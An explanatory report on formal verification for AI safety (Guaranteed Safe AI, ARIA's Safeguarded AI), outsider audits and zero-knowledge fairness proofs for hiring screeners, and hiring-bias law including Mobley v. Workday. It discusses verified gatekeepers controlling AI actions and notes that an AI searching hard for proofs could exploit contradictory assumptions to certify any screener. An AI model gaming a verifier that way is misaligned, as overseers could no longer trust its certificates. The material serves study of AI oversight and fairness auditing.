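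The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec dropped much of the detailed style guidance, but broad values can conflict too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the revision's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new document.

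### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of specification from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. A document that an AI system interprets for itself is at level 2. Their proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, aims for a higher level by using a mathematical specification, an explicit world model and a verifier.

In one version, the AI system can only propose actions, and the verifier uses the world model to check whether each one meets the specification. The proof has to cover only the proposed action, so it doesn't matter how large or opaque the AI system is.

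Suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a machine whose temperature must stay below 50 degrees. The temperature is now 43, and the system proposes less cooling for the next hour. If the world model predicts a rise of 2 to 6 degrees, the temperature will be at most 49 and the verifier accepts the proposal. If the model predicts a rise of 2 to 8 degrees, the temperature could reach 51, so the verifier rejects the proposal, although the actual rise might be only 5. Such a range is called a sound overapproximation because it may be wider than necessary but must always contain the true value.

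The guarantee can also limit the probability of a violation. Suppose the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A plan proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, that minimum is 97% for 30 steps and 69% for 365.

### Does the difficulty just move?

Andrew Dickson argues that such proofs apply to a simplified model, while the harm happens in the real world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that no bug would make the lander's software fail, but not that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the software. Dickson accepts that formal models can give rough estimates of failure rates, but doubts that they can rule out failure in complex physical systems. Dickson doesn't expect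 chatbots to come with proofs that they will never misinform anyone.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that Guaranteed Safe AI moves the problem without solving it, because developers still have to show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, working out directly what could go wrong and why. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model is far too large for verifiers. That is a strong objection to proofs about a network's weights, but it doesn't apply when the verifier checks only the proposed action.

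The published reply to both critics accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model, but argues that a model can be reliable without being exact, as in the cooling example. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a simpler backup controller can take over if they diverge. The verifier then has to show only that the system stays in a state from which the backup can recover, which may require looking just a few steps ahead. The reply adds that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that other people can at least inspect them if the model is explicit.

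The dispute is clearest over machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that these machines should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists don't know what all human DNA does. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests checking a narrower question, whether any protein encoded by a virus's genes could help the virus enter a human cell. That would require modelling pairs of proteins instead of whole bodies, and it would err on the side of caution, ruling out some useful gene therapies too. A proof of the narrower rule is more feasible partly because the rule leaves out other dangers, such as sequences that code for toxins.

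The reply also concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for something as open as natural language. The approach is also less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Harm from a hiring screener is such a problem, since a rejected nurse's prospects depend on her own choices and other employers' choices. The world model could allow for every possibility, but then the worst case after any rejection would be a year without work. If the rule forbids that outcome, only a screener that rejects nobody would pass.

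According to the reply, power grids and supply chains are more promising because people understand them well enough to model them. The remaining disagreement is largely about how far such models can extend and whether AI can help build them in time. Dickson expects AI to help with proofs but doubts it will soon help enough with models and specifications, which are harder.

### The programme in 2026

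The British research agency ARIA runs the largest project pursuing the idea, which has a budget of £59 million, began in 2024 and is due to end in 2027. The project originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

ARIA has since changed course twice. In late 2025 it cancelled plans to train specialised AI systems for the task, because it expected ordinary frontier models to be capable enough soon, and moved the £18 million into software tools for modelling and proof. It then dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk systems might not become openly available. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple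 as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

This brings the programme closer to what its critics thought feasible. Formal methods have their best record in software. In an earlier American programme, verified components on real systems, including a manned helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Ammann still plans to move on to areas such as energy and medical devices as the tools improve.

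ARIA's *Funded projects* also lists continuing work on the theory, including a project led by Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey on quantitative logic for machine learning. Both helped to develop the QLL training method described earlier. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* names LawZero and Atlas Computing among the other organisations involved and estimates that the field has the equivalent of 10 to 100 full-time staff.

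### When AI writes the proofs

AI systems can now write long formal proofs, and if a small separate program checks the proofs, nobody has to trust the AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple points out that such a checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

Lummis (2026), in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, notes that the most impressive AI proofs had been of mathematical theorems, and that the same techniques can't be applied directly to proving that a program meets its specification. Investment may also not go to the work that would improve safety. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter on the field, warns that money flowing into formal methods won't improve AI security by default.

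Even a perfect proof writer can't fix a bad specification. Suppose an employer asks for a screening program and a proof that everyone the program selects for interview has a nursing licence. A program that selects nobody satisfies this rule, and the proof is trivial. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes CLEVER, a set of test problems for AI systems that write verified programs. CLEVER's designers excluded specifications that have such empty solutions.

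If a world model's assumptions contradict each other, an AI system could prove that any screener is harmless, and the checker would accept the proof, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. This could happen if, for example, one assumption implies that every rejected applicant finds work within a year and another implies that some don't. An AI system that searches hard for acceptable proofs is more likely to find such a flaw, just as the chatbot that generated more answers was more likely to send a false one.

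Proofs that take little effort to produce are most useful where people can already state the rule precisely. In a hiring system, that includes the software that prepares applicants' data, applies the threshold and keeps records. Proofs about this code could rule out errors that a proof about the network alone would miss, but they wouldn't show that the screener does no harm.

AI can also help people examine a specification before they try to prove that a model meets it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise proposed rules and to find cases where two candidate rules give different results. For example, an AI system could show an employer a pool of applicants in which equalized odds and the four-fifths rule conflict.

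The employer would still have to decide which rule it wants, and applicants might disagree with its choice. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as proving gets easier, so people will need to check these most carefully. ARIA's programme treats collecting and combining the views of those affected as an open research problem, drawing on economics and psychology as well as mathematics.

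## Can an outsider check a model it does not control?

Many employers rent a screening model from a company that keeps the model's workings secret. The employer, a regulator and a rejected applicant are all outsiders, and what they can check depends on what the company lets them see.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What an outsider can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
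| Published selection rates | Demographic parity and the four-fifths rule, if the figures are true | Attribute invariance, error rates, causal criteria |
| Queries | Attribute invariance on the applications tried; selection and error rates, given a suitable pool of applicants | A proof for all inputs; proxy use inside the program |
| Weights | Attribute invariance and monotonicity for all inputs, if the network is small enough; proxy use | Whether the company really uses these weights; group rules, without data on applicants |
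| Training data | Biased past decisions; groups with few records | Causal criteria, without further assumptions; how the finished model treats new applicants |

An outsider can use published pass rates, which New York City requires of some employers, only to compare outcomes. If 50% of men and 38% of women pass, the ratio is 0.76. But those figures could come from a screener that penalises women or from one that ignores sex and rewards experience.

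An auditor who can submit applications can test attribute invariance without seeing the code, by submitting pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex. To measure selection rates, the auditor also needs a realistic pool of applicants, and to measure error rates, the auditor needs to know which of those applicants are qualified.

Even full access to a model cannot establish whether it is counterfactually fair, because the answer depends on a causal model. The same outcome data can fit more than one causal model, as Hardt and colleagues' two lending scenarios show.

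### How many applications an audit needs

Suppose that changing the name on an application alters a share p of a screener's decisions. An audit of n pairs of applications, each pair identical except for the name, finds at least one altered decision with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding one requires about 3/p pairs, which is 59 if p is 5%, 299 if p is 1%, and 2,995 if p is 0.1%.

It takes more pairs to find out whether the changes favour one sex. Let b be the share of pairs in which only the man passes and c the share in which only the woman does. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the auditor needs about

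n = 7.84 × (b + c − (b − c)²) / (b − c)²

With b = 4% and c = 2%, this gives about 1,170 pairs, or 2,340 applications. An auditor who compared unrelated men and women, about half of whom pass, would need 19,600 applications to detect the same 2-percentage-point gap. Pairing requires fewer applications because the two applicants in each pair differ only in sex.

An auditor can write as many paired applications as it likes for a rare group, so rarity doesn't make a paired test harder. But selection rates depend on who really applies. Estimating a group's rate to within 2 percentage points takes 4,612 of its members, by the Hoeffding calculation in the first section. The auditor therefore has to draw about 9,200 applicants if the group is half the pool, and about 461,000 if it is 1%.

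The number of groups also grows quickly when attributes intersect. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, five age bands and a yes-or-no entry for disability make 2 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 120 full combinations. Including groups that leave some attributes open, such as women over 60, brings the total to 3 × 7 × 6 × 3 − 1 = 377. Counted the same way, ten yes-or-no attributes make 59,048 groups.

Testing one attribute at a time can miss extreme discrimination. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of the applicants of each sex and half of each race, but no black women. In a 2019 follow-up on four real data sets, models that Agarwal and colleagues' method had made fair on single attributes still treated people with some combinations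 of attributes substantially worse.

An auditor who tests 377 groups, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, should expect about 19 false alarms even if the screener is perfectly fair. Dividing the permitted risk for each test by 377 keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, and raises the required sample from 4,612 to about 12,000 per group. A sample of that size is manageable for large groups, but if the smallest group makes up 0.1% of applicants, the auditor needs a pool of about 12 million.

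Kearns and colleagues avoid such numbers by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population, so a gap of 30 points for 0.1% of applicants counts as 0.0003. This weighting makes the audit feasible but gives the smallest groups very little protection. Finding the worst-treated group can also take too much computation, so Kearns and colleagues search for it with heuristics.

The company can run most of the evaluations itself, even if the auditor doesn't trust it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) analyses audits in which the company fixes its model before the auditor draws a sample. The company then evaluates every case in the sample, and the auditor repeats a few of those evaluations at random. To move an average by 2 percentage points, the company would have to falsify at least 2% of the results, and 149 random checks would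 have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Detecting an error of size g generally takes a sample of about 1/g² applicants, but only about 1/g evaluations by the auditor.

This helps most when each evaluation is expensive, for example when a panel has to judge whether an applicant was qualified. But the company's panel and the auditor's will honestly disagree about some applicants. Couteau and colleagues' method can allow for this only if g is more than twice the average disagreement, so it doesn't cover an error of 5 points when the panels disagree on 3% of applicants.

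### When the company can recognise an audit

A company that can recognise an audit may answer it differently from real applications. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of cheating: using a different model for the audit, and certifying the model on data chosen to make it look fair. A larger sample doesn't help against the first, because all the answers come from the wrong model.

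One remedy is for the auditor to collect real decisions beforehand from applicants willing to share them, and then include the same applications in the audit. If it includes 299 applications and all get the same decision as before, the auditor can be 95% confident that the audited model and the one that made the original decisions disagree on less than 1% of such applications. This works less well for a language model, whose answers may vary between runs anyway. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose in *FairZK* that a third party keep the test data secret, so that the company can't adjust its model to them in advance.

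An auditor can also sample without notice from decisions the company has already made. The company couldn't have known, when it made them, which ones the auditor would check. This method requires records that the company can't alter afterwards. For tests on generated applicants, Couteau and colleagues suggest basing the random choices on an unpredictable public number, such as a lottery result, so that neither side can pick convenient cases.

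The company can also bind itself to one model with a cryptographic commitment, a short string that it calculates from the weights and a secret random number. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the company can't find other weights that match it.

### How a zero-knowledge proof of fairness works

An outsider could most easily check a model against its commitment if the company handed over the weights. Companies resist this because competitors could copy the model. Vidal and Ferry also list released parameters as a possible source of private information about the people in the training data. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove a statement about the weights while keeping them secret.

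The company first commits to the model's weights by publishing a string computed from them. Everyone has to see the same string, because otherwise the company could commit to a different model for each applicant.

The model's owner then proves a property of the committed model. It does the calculation on its own computers, writes the steps as equations between whole numbers, and commits to the intermediate results. The proof system combines thousands of these equations into a few polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the checker picks one of 10¹⁹ points at random, a false equation has at most one chance in 10¹⁶ of passing. Random masks keep the values at that point from revealing anything about the weights.

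The proof only has to cover checking the answer, which can take far less computation than finding it. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove CROWN-type bounds, which enclose each unit's function between two straight lines. The company searches for good lines outside the proof. For an S-shaped function, a line stays above the curve throughout an interval if it is above the curve at both ends and wherever the two have the same slope. The slopes match at no more than two points, so the proof needs to check only four points in total.

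Finally, the company proves that each decision came from the committed model. An applicant's software can check this proof against the published string, usually in seconds. Without this step, the company could prove that one model is fair and use another.

### Four systems

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a personal certificate stating how far their unprotected features could change without changing the decision, whatever the values of their protected attributes. For each value of the protected attribute, the method finds the distance to the nearest decision boundary by searching outwards from the linear piece of the network's function that contains the applicant. The certificate gives the smallest of these distances, rounded down to reduce the computation needed for the proof.

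A valid certificate requires a check that the decisions agree, as well as the smallest distance. In the two-copy example from the section on verifiers, a man with a test result of 0.6 is 0.1 above his threshold, and a woman with the same result is 0.15 below hers. The smaller distance is 0.1, but the employer hires the man and rejects the woman. The main listing of the algorithm in *FairProof* doesn't show a check for this, and adding one would take one extra run for each value of the attribute.

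OATH, a system by Franzese and colleagues, lets a company prove that the gap between groups in its real decisions is within a limit. The company first commits to a model and proves that the model meets the limit on a calibration data set. When someone applies, the company returns a signed decision, and the applicant's software sends the auditor a fingerprint of the application and the decision. This takes about 0.2 seconds. Later, the company proves that the gap across all recorded decisions is within the limit. The auditor picks random records from each group, and the company proves that each record matches its fingerprint and that the decision in it came from the committed model.

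Suppose the true gap is 12 points and the limit is 10. To hide the other 2 points, the company has to falsify at least 1% of the records for one sex. If the auditor checks 300 records of each sex, it has at least a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95% chance of catching this. For a hidden gap of ε and ν checks per group, the formula is

chance of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

Franzese and colleagues check 3,800 records per group. At that number, a company that hides 1 point has about a five-in-a-billion chance of escaping detection. One passage in their paper gives the same chance for 1,000 checks per group, but the formula gives 0.7%.

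FairZK doesn't run the model on any applicants. It calculates an upper bound on the gap between two groups' average scores from the weights and a few statistics about the groups. For logistic regression the bound is

0.25 × |w·δ| + 0.5 × |w|·Δ

where w contains the weights, δ the differences between the groups' average features, and Δ the furthest that anyone's features lie from their group's average. Take a screener that uses only experience, with a weight of 0.2. If men average 15 years, women average 10, and nobody is more than 15 years from their group's average, the bound is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a gap can never exceed 1 and this bound proves nothing.

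In the tests, too, all 18 models had bounds above 1, from 1.17 to more than 2,000, while their actual gaps were between 0 and 0.25. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose and suggest using them to compare models of the same design, since the bounds were lower for fairer models. But an outsider who sees only one bound can't tell whether the gap is acceptable. Two groups with equal average scores can also have different selection rates.

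The newest system, Zhong and colleagues' PANDA, proves that a network's decision stays the same throughout a small range around one input. The published version lets every feature of that input vary by the same amount, so a range wide enough to include both sexes would also include very different careers. A hiring company would therefore need a separate proof for each sex and a check that the two decisions agree.

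| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | How far one applicant's features can change without changing the decision | About 130 parameters | 1.2 to 4 minutes per applicant | 43.5 KB for a credit model |
| OATH | The gap across recorded decisions is within a limit | 130 parameters tested, 42.5 million estimated | 1.6 hours tested, 112 days estimated, per million decisions | 231 to 451 MB for small networks, in Zhang and colleagues' version |
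| FairZK | An upper bound on the gap in average scores | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds, once per model | 1,175 MB |
| PANDA | One decision stays the same within a small range | 2.9 million parameters | 4 to 6 minutes per input | 17 to 32 MB |

The times come from different computers, and the largest models did not screen applicants. PANDA's largest networks classified images of digits. The only fairness network in its tests was a tiny one from FairProof, for which generating the proof took 35 seconds and produced a 4 MB file. The code that Zhong and colleagues tested also left out the part that keeps the weights secret. They estimate that including it would multiply the proving time by a small constant.

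OATH checks the property closest to what a hiring regulator would want to know. For large models, most of its computation goes into proving individual decisions, so faster ways to prove them would speed it up. They would also allow a simpler test of attribute invariance for one applicant, which would compare the model's proved decisions with each sex entered. Zhang and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that can prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in 15 minutes on graphics processors. At that speed, the test would take about half an hour per applicant, which is too slow for all applicants but feasible for a random sample.

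### What stays outside the proof

A zero-knowledge proof takes its input data as given, so it can't show that an applicant has 12 years of experience, or that the software that read the résumé counted them correctly. Franzese and colleagues assume that applicants tell the truth and leave enforcement to legal penalties. They also assume that the company can't invent applicants and that neither applicants nor the auditor collude with it.

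Proofs about training have the same limit. A company can prove that it trained a model correctly on a committed data set, but *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that such proofs assume someone has authenticated the data by other means. Even authentic hiring records may contain discriminatory decisions. FairZK can take its statistics from a national census, but an employer's applicants may differ from the national population.

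FairZK and PANDA also round a model's weights so that the proof can handle them as whole numbers. PANDA's proof shows only that the rounded calculation of the bounds meets the required conditions. In tests, PANDA agreed with the ordinary verifier on every claim that the verifier proved, but Zhong and colleagues leave for future work a proof that rounding never makes a certificate wrong. Until then, a valid proof doesn't strictly guarantee the behavior of the original network, or even of a rounded copy.

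The company may also prove the wrong property. OATH's certification step can give men and women different thresholds, so a model that passes may violate attribute invariance. A screener that never receives applicants' sex but relies on hair length could get a favorable certificate from FairProof. Zhong and colleagues warn that companies could present certificates selectively, and that keeping weights secret prevents other inspections that a certificate doesn't replace. A regulator could reduce selective presentation by specifying the property and choosing at random the decisions for which the company must provide proofs.

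## What does the law require of hiring systems, and is it enforced?

Outsiders often learn only what the law makes a company disclose about its hiring screener. Few laws require anyone to show that a screener satisfies a particular formula. Most forbid discrimination in general terms, or require employers to publish figures, keep records and notify applicants.

### New York City's ratios

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It covers tools that score, classify or recommend applicants. Before using one, an employer must have an independent audit less than a year old, post a summary of the results, and give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice.

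The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares selection rates in the same way as the four-fifths rule. Auditors calculate it for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women. They don't have to examine age or disability. Unlike the four-fifths rule, Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.76 and keep using its screener.

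If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The ratio between these shares can differ a lot from the ratio between the groups' actual selection rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 14 of them are men, the selection rates are 14% for men and 6% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

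Combining different jobs can also hide a disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for engineering jobs, and the same numbers apply for nursing jobs. A screener passes 50% of the men and 30% of the women for engineering, and the reverse for nursing. The ratio of the lower pass rate to the higher is 0.6 for each job but 1 overall. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research with a similar conclusion, that a tool can pass an audit of its overall figures and still systematically screen out particular groups.

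### Who complies

In a December 2025 audit covering July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one violation among 32 companies. The state's auditors found 17 potential violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

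For *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition, and they don't have to publish the answer. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, people made the final choice themselves but followed biased recommendations, which suggests that tools outside this definition can still affect who gets an interview.

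The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation. Using an unaudited tool for 100 days could therefore cost $149,000. But an employer with a bad ratio may still have saved money by not posting it, because a posted ratio of 0.5 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and the city was unlikely to contact an employer that posted nothing. The city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

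### State laws and the EU AI Act

Since January 2026, an Illinois law, HB 3773, has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring. It also bans using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires employers to tell applicants and employees when they use AI. A list of a screener's inputs shows whether it receives zip codes. But a feature such as distance from the office can carry much of the same information, and only the broader ban on discriminatory effects applies to it.

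The California Civil Rights Council's rules on automated decisions have been in force since October 2025. They define a proxy as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one, but don't say how close the correlation must be. Datta and colleagues' formula for proxy use requires a number for this. Employers must keep data from their automated systems for four years, so an investigator can work out selection rates later. If someone sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Separate privacy rules, which apply to automated employment decisions from January 2027, require larger businesses to tell people about such systems and explain them on request.

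Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed its effective date from February to June 2026, then replaced the law before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026.

Under Connecticut's SB 5, an employer's use of an automated tool has been no defence to a discrimination claim since October 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may consider bias testing, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. Requirements to tell applicants about a tool's purpose and the data it uses take effect in October 2027.

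The EU AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their developers will have to manage risks, examine training data for bias, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Employers will have to keep logs, inform applicants and assign trained people to oversee the systems. The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. Developers of hiring systems normally assess their own compliance.

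| Law | Applies from | What someone outside the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 | Posted ratios by sex and race |
| California, Civil Rights Council rules | October 2025 | Selection rates, from stored records, in an investigation or lawsuit |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | Whether zip code is an input; selection rates, in an investigation or lawsuit |
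| Connecticut, SB 5 | October 2026 | Nothing new until the disclosures begin in 2027 |
| EU AI Act, hiring systems | December 2027 | Documents and logs, if an authority asks for them |

None of these laws asks for a proof of attribute invariance. They mostly concern outcomes.

### The change in federal policy

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact discrimination, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed them to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment laws, told its staff to close pending complaints based on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and called the EEOC's entire interpretation of disparate impact unconstitutional.

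A December 2025 order also criticised the states, saying that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on groups. Adjusting a model to avoid such effects could make accurate predictions less accurate, but it could also improve a model that had learned from biased decisions.

An executive order can't repeal a statute, and in 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law. Applicants can still sue without the government's help. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a brief the EEOC filed in 2024 supporting one such applicant, Derek Mobley.

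### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, in February 2023.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the central claims to proceed. The *Mobley v. Workday order* (2024) treats Workday as the employers' agent because its tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent, even if an employer used them to sort applicants by age. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

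In May 2025 Lin let other applicants join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020. They qualify if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them but did not recommend them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in that period. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to withhold notice from the people affected. The decision was preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley had to meet as a "low bar".

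Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law protects only employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had accepted that argument, but Lin rejected it in March 2026. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

By then the plaintiffs had added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss the California claims, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also let a disability claim based on proxies proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that one plaintiff alleges such tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's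 claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

The plaintiffs asked in September to represent classes of applicants. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday argued there is no evidence its AI scored or screened most of those people. Lin will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

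### Is leaving out the attribute a defence?

Workday told HR Dive that its technology considers only job qualifications, "not protected traits like race, age, or disability". If that is true, it mainly helps Workday against claims of intentional discrimination. To prove disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show that a protected group did significantly worse, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the disparity. They don't have to show that the software received anyone's age or race.

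In the 2024 order, Lin accepted that a tool could plausibly infer age and race. Mobley's applications gave 1995 as his graduation year and listed a degree from a historically Black college. The radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, identifies the college as Morehouse, which was also one of the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's test of anonymous résumés. Lin still dismissed the intent claims because knowing about a disparity is different from intending it. The remaining claims do not depend on intent, so a proof of attribute invariance would not defeat them.

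In race and sex cases, an employer can defend a practice as job-related, but plaintiffs can overcome that defence by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Employers have an easier defence in age cases, where they need only have relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

### The missing evidence

A long run of rejections is weak evidence of what caused it. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. If each of Mobley's applications had that average chance of an offer, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 0.04%. With a 2% chance each time, it would be 13%. Nobody can tell which chance is closer to his without comparing applicants across groups.

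Workday tests its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the test data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects the data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that the judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday then argued in November that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age. The expert couldn't have done so directly, because the data the plaintiffs had obtained contained no ages. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation year could stand in for age when notifying applicants. Graduation year, which a screener might use to discriminate by age, might also help an expert detect that discrimination.

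Workday's stronger argument is that the plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections and silence from employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from those that had not. By its count, there were 112 employers in the first group and nearly 500 in the second. This weakens any inference from the rejections alone that the features caused them. It doesn't show that the features have no effect, because the statements don't include selection rates and come from people who joined the lawsuit.

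In a separate case, applicants sued Eightfold in January 2026, arguing that its candidate rankings amount to credit reports. Marbella (2026) explains in *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* that the law on credit reports requires companies to disclose their data to the people concerned and correct disputed entries. If that law covers the rankings, applicants could find errors such as a wrong employment date, which no proof about the model would reveal.

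### Testing needs the data that blindness removes

Calculating selection rates requires knowing applicants' race and sex. Employers can ask applicants to volunteer this information and keep it from the screener, but some applicants decline to answer, and New York City doesn't let auditors guess their race or sex. Disability data is even harder to get because American employers generally may not ask about disability before making a job offer, so they can't easily test whether a screener penalises medical leave.

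European data protection law treats data on ethnicity and health, but not sex or age, as especially sensitive and restricts its use. The AI Act makes an exception when developers strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

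Testing also creates legal risk. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so the results stay privileged. But California and Connecticut give weight to evidence of testing, and an employer that relies on its results in court will probably have to reveal them.

Acting on the results can be unlawful too. Since 1991, federal law has banned adjusting scores on employment-related tests, or using different cut-offs, by race or sex. If a screener counts as such a test, the group thresholds that Hardt and colleagues propose are illegal in American hiring. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. An employer may discard results for that reason only if it has strong evidence that keeping them would expose it to liability for disparate impact.

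The Court did not object to considering the effects on different groups while designing a test. An employer therefore faces less legal risk if it chooses between equally accurate blind models before it uses any of them. This option follows from Höltgen and Oliver's point about model multiplicity.
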